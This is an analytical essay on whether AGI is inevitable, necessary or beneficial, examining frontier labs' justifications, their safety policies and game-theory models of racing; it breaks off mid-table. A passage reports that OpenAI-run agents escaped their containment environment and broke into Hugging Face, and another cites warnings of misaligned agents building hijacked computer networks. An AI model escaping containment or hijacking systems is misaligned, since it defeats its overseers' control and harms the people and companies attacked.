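# Is AGI inevitable, necessary or beneficial? The arguments frontier AI labs use to justify their work, and the evidence for and against them

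## The three claims and what each would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. A handful of companies are trying to build it. They are among the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the heads of the top labs regard human extinction through AI as a real possibility. Their reasons for building AGI anyway amount to three claims. The inevitability claim is that AGI will come no matter what any person, company or state now chooses. The necessity claim is that without AGI, humanity cannot solve some grave problem, or cannot solve it in time. The benefit claim is that AGI would make the world much better, provided it is aligned, which roughly means that it does what its makers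 or users intend.

### The terms

People who argue about AGI often mean different things by it, and a forecast of its arrival is only as precise as the definition behind it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's later page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition than either. In a conversation published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says AGI should have every cognitive capability of the human mind, including the ability to come up with a conjecture worth proving.

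*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kind of test batteries that psychologists give people. The models of 2025 did not meet that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes their profile as jagged, very strong in knowledge but seriously weak in long-term memory storage. This result applies only to those models, but it shows how a system might do a good deal of paid work and still miss a stricter standard. Two people could therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived while agreeing on every fact about the system.

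Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. "Aligned" doesn't specify whose intentions the system follows or whether they are good, so a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant. Narrow AI, or tool AI, handles one task or field. Its best-known success is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Hassabis and Manyika's conversation, the program learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and DeepMind then used it to predict about 200 million more.

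### Where the claims come from

The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the necessity claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, a loop now called recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote this line without the condition. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and doubted that anyone could meet the condition. He also made one of the strongest versions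 of the inevitability claim, that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government on Earth lived in deadly fear of it.

Seven years later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite lesson from similar fears. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he called for "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology where these were too dangerous. This was a call for technological restraint, the decision to forgo a technology that is feasible and useful. He cited the United States' abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent, but admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with large commercial markets. Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed the idea as unrealistic. The labs took up the more hopeful strand. Hassabis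 has told Fortune that he started DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". That slogan combines the claims of benefit and necessity, since it treats general intelligence as the step before all the other solutions. DeepMind's own AlphaFold fits this order poorly, because it solved a problem before general intelligence had been achieved.

### The claims as arguments

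Set out in steps, the inevitability claim looks like this:

1. AGI is possible; no law of nature prevents it.
2. AGI is so valuable, commercially and militarily, that some capable actor will always want to build it.
3. Nobody, alone or together with others, can hold back every such actor for good.
4. Therefore someone will build AGI, whatever any person, company or state now chooses.

The inevitability claim depends almost entirely on the premise that nobody can hold everyone back. Vinge defended this premise by saying that automation confers such an advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. This is a good argument only against a ban that misses some capable actors, so its strength depends on how many actors have the means and how easily the others can monitor them.

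The necessity claim needs these steps:

1. Humanity faces a grave danger, such as a pandemic, climate change or an asteroid.
2. Without AGI, people will not overcome the danger, or not in time.
3. With AGI, they will.
4. AGI does not bring a danger as grave as the one it removes.
5. Therefore humanity needs AGI.

Advocates seldom state the fourth premise, though it matters most when the danger in question is an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), because AGI may itself be such a risk. The second premise requires AGI to be better than everything else people could do, including using narrow AI. Hassabis gives a rough test for the problems that today's AI techniques can tackle: the problem involves searching an enormous number of combinations, there is enough data or a good simulator, and there is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise.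 A narrow system may be enough for a problem that passes this test. The third premise is the doubtful one when the obstacle is that governments will not act on what they already know.

For the benefit claim the steps are:

1. AGI would greatly increase the amount of skilled cognitive work the world can do.
2. That work would bring large gains in health, wealth and knowledge.
3. If AGI is aligned, the gains will reach most people and outweigh what they lose through it, such as jobs or political power.
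4. Therefore AGI, if aligned, would make the world much better.

Someone can accept this conditional conclusion and still think that building AGI now is reckless, because the argument includes no estimate of how likely developers are to achieve alignment.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People use "inevitable" for at least four statements:

- AGI is possible in principle.
- AGI is certain to come eventually.
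- AGI is certain to come by a given date.
- AGI is certain to come whatever anyone chooses.

Possibility is the weakest of these. Hassabis points to the brain as an existence proof that general intelligence can arise in a physical system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible and that the usual reply (brains are physical, physical systems are computable, so a computer can do what a brain does) does not show otherwise. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the questions in this debate that scientific proof cannot decide. Even if AGI is possible, that does not make it inevitable, necessary or beneficial.

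The case for "eventually" usually rests on long trends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that growth in any single technology levels off in an S-curve, but argues that each technology builds on the last, so the whole series grows exponentially. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis replies that what looks like an exponential may be the middle of one large S-curve. Fisher and Severini find neither argument convincing. Modis once fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected a plateau of about 72 per cent, but use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent. They attribute a more cautious position to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that superintelligence is likely if present trends continue and if it proves feasible. Being likely under those conditions does not make it inevitable in the ordinary sense.

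Even if AGI will come eventually, it doesn't follow that anyone should build it now. Borretti's essay *On Inevitability* (2026) compares this to death, since knowing that I will die someday is no reason to die today. Over a long enough future almost anything happens, including human extinction, and this gives nobody a reason to hurry it along. Forty more years of life are worth having even though they end, and forty years to prepare for AGI might be too. A defender could object that the comparison is unfair because death is bad and AGI may be wonderful. That may be so, but then the reason for building AGI now is the benefit claim, not inevitability.

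Borretti fixes this by calling AGI "n-inevitable" if it is certain to come within n years. Setting a date helps because the claim can then be proven wrong, as some have been. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected the curve of progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

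Even a correct forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year does not show that it will arrive whatever anyone chooses, because a forecast averages over the choices people might make, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95 per cent chance that governments do nothing, in which case AGI is certain to arrive by that year, and a 5 per cent chance that they agree on strict limits, in which case the chance of AGI by then is 10 per cent. The overall forecast is 95.5 per cent, even though strict limits would cut the chance from 100 per cent to 10. The forecast is high only because governments are unlikely to choose the limits.

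"Anyone" is ambiguous too. It may be that no single company could prevent AGI by withdrawing, but that all the companies and governments together could. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy asked members of the forum LessWrong whether people could simply decide not to build it. One reply said that in theory they could, collectively, but that it would be hard to get everyone to agree and to keep the agreement even in private. This is a pessimistic forecast about cooperation. It deserves testing, and a working agreement would refute it. Technological determinism goes further. In the strong form that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes and rejects, technology follows its own logic and dictates how society changes. Anyone who holds this view has to explain away every case in which people did choose otherwise. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds something like it in a 2024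 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which the story of AI begins with people melting sand to make chips, so that a long series of decisions reads like a natural process.

### From the claims to "our lab should build it"

Borretti describes an executive's reasoning: AGI is inevitable and close, so we must build it first, and build it right. But even if all three claims are true, a lab more careless than any of its rivals clearly should not build AGI. Whether a lab should build it therefore depends on facts about that lab, which none of the claims contains. Taken alone, the inevitability claim even weakens the case for building, since if AGI comes whatever the lab does, the world will have it without the lab. The necessity claim shows at most that someone should build AGI, and the benefit claim covers only what happens if alignment succeeds.

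To reach its conclusion the lab needs three more premises:

1. Its building AGI makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.
2. No safer route gives the same good.
3. The lab may impose the remaining risk on people who have not agreed to it.

For the first of these, the lab needs to show a favourable counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. A lab that believes AGI is inevitable can still claim such an impact. Vinge compared the coming of superhuman intelligence to an avalanche that people cannot stop but whose starting conditions they can set, and a lab may hope to set them well. It must then also account for any harm caused by its own entry. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to move first. Even a careful lab may leave the world worse off if it frightens its rivals into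 racing, which means speeding up their own AI development mainly to be ahead. Under OpenAI's Charter, the company would also fulfil its mission if its work helped others to reach beneficial AGI, so building AGI itself is one of several means to that end.

The safer routes include narrow AI, an agreement to hold off, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. It would be unfair to fault a lab for not taking routes that no company can take, such as imposing a worldwide pause. But a lab can build narrow tools, do safety research on other people's models, or lobby for limits that bind its competitors as well as itself, and it has to show why building AGI is better than these.

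Good expected results do not settle whether a lab is morally permitted to build AGI. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still may not perform it on a competent patient who has not consented. On the other hand, an airport can open without the consent of every household under its flight path, because a government decides on their behalf, under laws they can change. A lab would need some comparable authority, or it would have to argue that it adds no risk because a more dangerous developer would otherwise get there first. I think the second justification is better for a lab without a public mandate, but it rests on the lab's own estimate of its counterfactual impact. Joy held himself to the simpler rule that he would be obliged to stop working on his software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and he made no exception for cases where others would continue.

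### What the evidence can settle

Lab documents establish what the companies claim and have promised, but they are weak evidence that the claims are true, since the companies profit from the conclusion. Models of racing show what rivals would do given certain payoffs and information, not whether real rivals are in that position. A single historical case of capable states giving up a valuable technology disproves the claim that people never do this, while a long list of technologies that people went ahead with does not prove that they will go ahead with AGI. Facts about chips, money and staff show how many actors would have to agree to a limit today, but they don't establish how long that number will stay small.

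For the claim that AGI is necessary, estimates of the risk from asteroids or pandemics show how large a danger is and sometimes how much time is left to deal with it, but not whether AGI would help. Measured results in science and medicine show what existing AI systems have achieved and whether narrow systems were enough, but any conclusion about AGI is extrapolated from them. Cost-benefit models can estimate how much risk a given benefit would justify, but they require the probability of catastrophe and the value of the lives at stake as inputs, and much of the disagreement is about those two values.

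It takes argument to decide whether a world with aligned AGI would be good to live in, and whether a company may risk other people's lives to reach it. Surveys are more useful for some questions than others. Most researchers could be wrong about when AGI will arrive, and polling them would not reveal the error. But the public can report how much risk it is willing to accept, and its answer counts directly towards whether a lab has permission to take that risk.

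## How the labs justify building AGI: their documents

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Seven months later the two men and several researchers founded OpenAI.

Altman was using the inevitability claim to justify founding a lab. That argument works only if the lab would also handle AGI better than Google and would not make Google hurry. He addressed the first point by suggesting that the technology could belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He did not discuss how Google would react.

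### Reasons for founding a lab

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise fits the benefit claim, because if the goal is for humanity to have a safe AGI, it doesn't matter who builds it. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. OpenAI also used the Charter to justify building AGI, arguing that safety and policy work alone would give it too little influence, so it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities.

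Hassabis relies more on the claim that AGI is necessary. He has said in interviews that he would be very worried about society if something as transformative as AI were not coming. This is a reason to want AGI to exist, and it fits his account of why he started DeepMind. Someone could agree with him and still ask why a company owned by Google should build AGI, or why more tools like AlphaFold would not be enough.

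Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest account of a founding decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medical research. He soon saw serious risks too, and wondered whether to work in the field at all. He decided to because he thought the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, so a careful company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. The claims that AGI is inevitable, necessary or beneficial all leave out this premise about counterfactual impact.

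Anthropic gives a shorter version of this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a long statement of the values it wants the model to have. The constitution calls Anthropic's strategy "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, so it presents the bet as the best choice in a bad situation. The argument depends on whether powerful AI is in fact coming regardless, and it leaves out the option of doing safety research and lobbying without building frontier models.

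In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He used the word "inevitable" to urge preparation. He also holds that the risks depend on human choices. The two claims are consistent only if the arrival of powerful AI is inevitable but its outcome is not.

### Why safety researchers might need frontier models

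*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains why Anthropic would not settle for research alone. It argues that some dangerous abilities and behaviours appear only in the most capable models, so nobody can study them in small ones, and that some safety methods work only with capable models. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and weak models are bad at criticism. Claude's constitution adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models.

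An incident in the summer of 2026 supports the first part. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that agents run by OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers could not have learned how agents capable of such an attack behave by studying models too weak to carry one out.

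The main objection is that building frontier models speeds everyone up. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Anthropic acknowledged the same trade-off in 2023. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has ten years before AI becomes dangerous and that a new lab's entry shortens this to eight. The lab must then raise the yearly amount of useful safety research by a quarter to keep the total the same. If the field has only four years and entry cuts them to two, the lab must double it. In general, if entry shortens *T* years by *d*, research per year has to grow by more than *d*/(*T* − *d*) for the total to rise, so the same loss of time is harder to make up when the danger is closer.

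A second objection also draws on Amodei's writing. In his September 2026 essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the need for frontier models is a reason to keep studying the existing ones rather than train the next. A defender could answer that new models fail in new ways, and that a lab which stops today will soon be studying obsolete systems. But those systems will become obsolete only if other labs carry on, so this defence again relies on the claim that AGI is inevitable.

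Researchers also do not have to build a frontier model to study one. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with employee-level access, and people with that access could do much of the research that Anthropic says requires a frontier lab. Someone still has to train the models, but several companies do not have to compete to do so.

It is also unclear whether research at the frontier is producing enough safety. Curi and colleagues reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best. The research may still have been useful, since the field might have known even less without it, but access to frontier models has not yet produced the results the argument depends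 on.

### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that Anthropic will also make its rivals safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract staff, so rivals have to match those practices. It also releases risk analyses that help the public judge the industry. Amodei insists that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

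His evidence comes mostly from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He does not name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this. A public example came in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is how a race to the top should work, at least as far as promises go. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, finds that the labs have let evaluators in but not given them the full access the labs promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

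Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as leading a "race to the top" on safety, and rivals respond to both. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so improving them doesn't make up for encouraging rivals to race. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

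Amodei admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company not in the lead. This weakens the case for leading, since a lab in second place would give up some influence but would also do less to speed up the field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September 2026, believes the opposite, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Their disagreement is largely about how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, which neither man can observe.

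### Releasing models and loosening promises

A lab that has built a model still has to justify releasing it. *Core Views* says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This applies the inevitability claim to a single release, because one more release changes little when others have already released something similar. But every lab can reason this way about the others, and many small steps that each look harmless can still move the whole field forward.

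Altman gave the US Senate a different justification in 2023. He said OpenAI could either give people and institutions time to adjust to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach calls this a false choice because it assumes that OpenAI will build the system. Altman's comparison is a fair argument for gradual release over sudden release, but not against a law that limits what OpenAI may build.

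Anthropic has also used the inevitability claim to weaken a safety commitment. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is that a pause by one lab achieves little if a close rival will build the dangerous model anyway.

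Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, had already defended revising such promises. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compares companies' safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tests and improves. He argues that waiting for mature research could take decades, so critics should focus less on how rigorous the commitments are and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. This is a good defence of changing a badly designed test or threshold, but a weaker defence of dropping the pause, which made the rest of the policy binding. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A promise that applies only to a lab with a significant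 lead would therefore seldom apply, especially when the race is close.

Anthropic could reply that an empty promise is worse than an honest one, and that it would rather admit what competition allows. That is reasonable, but it changes the calculated bet, because part of the reason for preferring a safety-focused lab at the frontier was that it would hold back when others would not.

### What the labs changed in late 2026

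Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. According to the Indian Express, his view had hardened after companies began using AI to help build its successors and after the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed pacing AI development in three steps: embedded evaluators, shared standards and limits among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

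The November sequel turned this into an outline for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency would also block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no values for these thresholds.

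Amodei keeps the benefit claim and much of the inevitability claim. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so the other two would count against a pause even if every country agreed to it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say outright whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties, and why he thinks companies can build AI safely. The first answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to one that China ignores, a problem that a treaty could in principle fix. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies can't build AI safely, but he does not describe what would change its mind.

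Amodei gives up the idea that nobody can control the speed of AI development. In February Anthropic had exempted itself from pausing if it lacked a significant lead. In November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though its rivals were close behind. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he no longer expects the race to the top to be enough by itself. Anthropic still does much less on its own than it wants the law to require. Lotz reports that the company waits 14 days before a new model may help improve its successors, while Amodei would require everyone to wait 60 to 90. This gap is roughly what one would expect of a company that wants to slow down but fears losing its place. According to Diario TI, he presents these voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

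OpenAI conceded more in writing. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that if building superintelligence meant that people lost control of their future, they would choose not to build it at all. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

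This is very different from Altman's 2015 email. A company that would rather never build superintelligence believes people can choose not to build it, at least if enough of them agree. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that OpenAI makes an even bigger concession, that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. The claim that AGI will be beneficial has alignment as its only condition, but for systems far beyond human understanding, OpenAI now adds that people must still be able to control them.

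The concession concerns superintelligence, whereas Curi and colleagues reported in September that OpenAI's leaders were already talking openly about the arrival of AGI. So it does not call OpenAI's existing work into question. The company proposes to measure progress partly by how accurately a model predicts text (its perplexity), which OpenAI treats as the nearest thing it has to an IQ score for models. It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, the post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check it or provide a penalty for a lab that ignores it.

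The post is also in tension with the Charter. In 2018 OpenAI imagined that one good project would get close to AGI and that others would join it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now favours a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner, and wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not put at a disadvantage. OpenAI could hold both views, for example by keeping the promise to assist as a last resort. But the Charter would ease the pressure to race by reducing the number of competitors, whereas the post accepts continued competition and relies on rules that nobody has yet written.

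Some critics think none of this goes far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, takes the opposite position, arguing that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", a national version of the inevitability claim. Amodei also fears losing to China, but thinks restrictions on selling it advanced chips leave room to slow down.

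### The charge of self-interest

Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, and some critics think its proposals serve the company. Fisher and Severini quote a similar charge from 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some of the chief executives warning about AI stood to profit from regulation that would create "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source competitors.

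Two versions of this criticism appeared within a day or so of the new essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that rules written for labs with many lawyers would let those labs shape the rules and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and alleges that the outside auditors would come from a movement tied to Anthropic by funding, friendship and marriage.

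Amodei's proposal partly answers Le Pogam. Its rules would apply only to frontier companies, so they would not burden a small startup, but a startup would become subject to them just as it became a serious competitor. Other parts of the proposal are harder to explain as protection for Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with the new law to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company seeking protection would ask for the opposite on both points. The regulators he proposes could block Anthropic's own models. He also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though only he and his colleagues know how much.

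The writer Saanya Ojha rejects the charge on other grounds. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, she describes Amodei as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to report what he sees. He may well be sincere, but he could still propose rules that suit his company. Quartz treats his January essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement", which seems fair. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

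Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has a different suspicion. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If the labs are doing this, they are using talk of regulation to avoid it, rather than seeking regulation to protect themselves. The two suspicions can't both be true of the same company and the same bill. Lobbying records and the wording of amendments would help show which is right. Auditors' financial ties are also on record, and a law could exclude auditors with ties to the companies they inspect without anyone having to determine Amodei's motives.

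### Studies of the rhetoric

Leach studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages of a few lines by theme and found three themes that industry witnesses often invoked and senators took up: AI would bring tremendous benefits, it was inevitable, and American companies had to lead it for the sake of American values.

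The witnesses used these themes to argue for light rules. An IBM executive asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses, not of the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven approach. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

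Leach also shows how claims lose their qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal spoke of enormously productive uses, such as curing cancer and developing technology to stop climate change, without that caveat. The order of events fits Leach's view that the industry shaped the senators' thinking, but not in every case. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Dally did not testify until the third. The image was evidently already in circulation. The industry may have introduced it, but the hearings can't show that. Leach selects representative passages and does not measure what the senators believed beforehand. Her figure for the industry's share is also uncertain, because she counts ten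 of sixteen participants although 21 people testified.

She finds a contradiction in the industry's case, which presents AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation might stall it. The witnesses could reply that AI will be developed somewhere regardless, but that strict American rules could determine where. That would make their position consistent, but they would then be making a claim about national advantage rather than claiming that nobody can stop AI.

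In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett compares two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds that both men, besides appealing to history, distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, admit risks without weakening their optimism, and make their firms seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses. They do this partly by using "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the company. Both essays present the world's poor as people who will benefit, but not as people with a say in what the labs build.

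This kind of reading can fault a writer as reckless for ignoring the risks, but also accuse him of mentioning them only to look reasonable. Barkett therefore asks whether admitting the risks changes the rest of the argument, for instance by narrowing the writer's later claims or introducing real alternatives. By that test, Amodei's November 2026 essay does better than his 2024 essay, because it leads to a delay in training and a proposal that regulators could block his own models. It still dismisses a pause in a single sentence. Barkett claims only that the essays are attempts to establish a picture of the future. He has no evidence on how readers responded, and he does not argue that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI.

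Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The labs' history fits this. Altman wanted a new lab because he thought AI was unstoppable, and each new lab gives the others a reason to hurry. But companies might race for the profits even if they thought AGI could be stopped, so it's hard to tell how much the belief matters. The belief also isn't false just because it helps to make itself true, though governments could weaken it by making restraint look possible.

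Groups other than companies also talk this way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will kill everyone, with a manifesto by Andreessen and a statement from DAIR, a research institute concerned with present harms. It concludes that all three traditions treat the path of AI as predetermined, which narrows the choice of policies. Its own evidence is more mixed. It reports that the first group calls for the world to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and that DAIR wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems, neither of which makes sense if the path is fixed.

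The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into chips and data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It also doubts that AI models are as capable as the industry claims, though this part of its case dates from 2025, before releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its best example of the necessity claim comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt played down data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that people are too bad at coordinating to solve climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute replies that climate action lacks political will, international cooperation and material support, which no machine supplies. This reply addresses the claim directly and doesn't depend on Schmidt's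 stake in AI, which is a good reason not to take his word for it but doesn't make him wrong.

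## Models of racing: does "someone else will build it" justify building?

Altman's reason for founding OpenAI in 2015 was that someone would build AI anyway, and it would be better if that were not Google. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this kind of argument. Given what each rival wants and knows, it can show whether building is the best response to the others, and whether everyone's best responses together produce an outcome nobody wanted.

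### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse. "They" usually means China, but can mean another lab. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument as a game with numerical payoffs before arguing against it. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to race or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

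| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. This result depends only on how the payoffs rank, not on their size.

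Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes similar pressure on the labs. A lab that waits gives its rivals time to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over AI research, because a lab that paused for a month could then lose several months of progress. This pressure explains why no lab wants to slow down first, but it does not show that a lab would keep racing if the others stopped, which the prisoner's dilemma also requires.

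### Adding a shared catastrophe

A race might also end in disaster for both sides. Suppose that if A races alone, a catastrophe has probability *p* and is worth −*C* to each side, where losing the race is worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − *pC* to A, while mutual restraint is still worth 3, so A prefers mutual restraint when *p*(4 + *C*) is more than 1. If *p* is above 25 per cent, A prefers restraint even when a catastrophe is no worse than losing. If *p* is 10 per cent, A prefers restraint only when *C* is more than 6.

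Take a risk of 10 per cent when one side races, 20 per cent when both do, and a catastrophe worth −10. The table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
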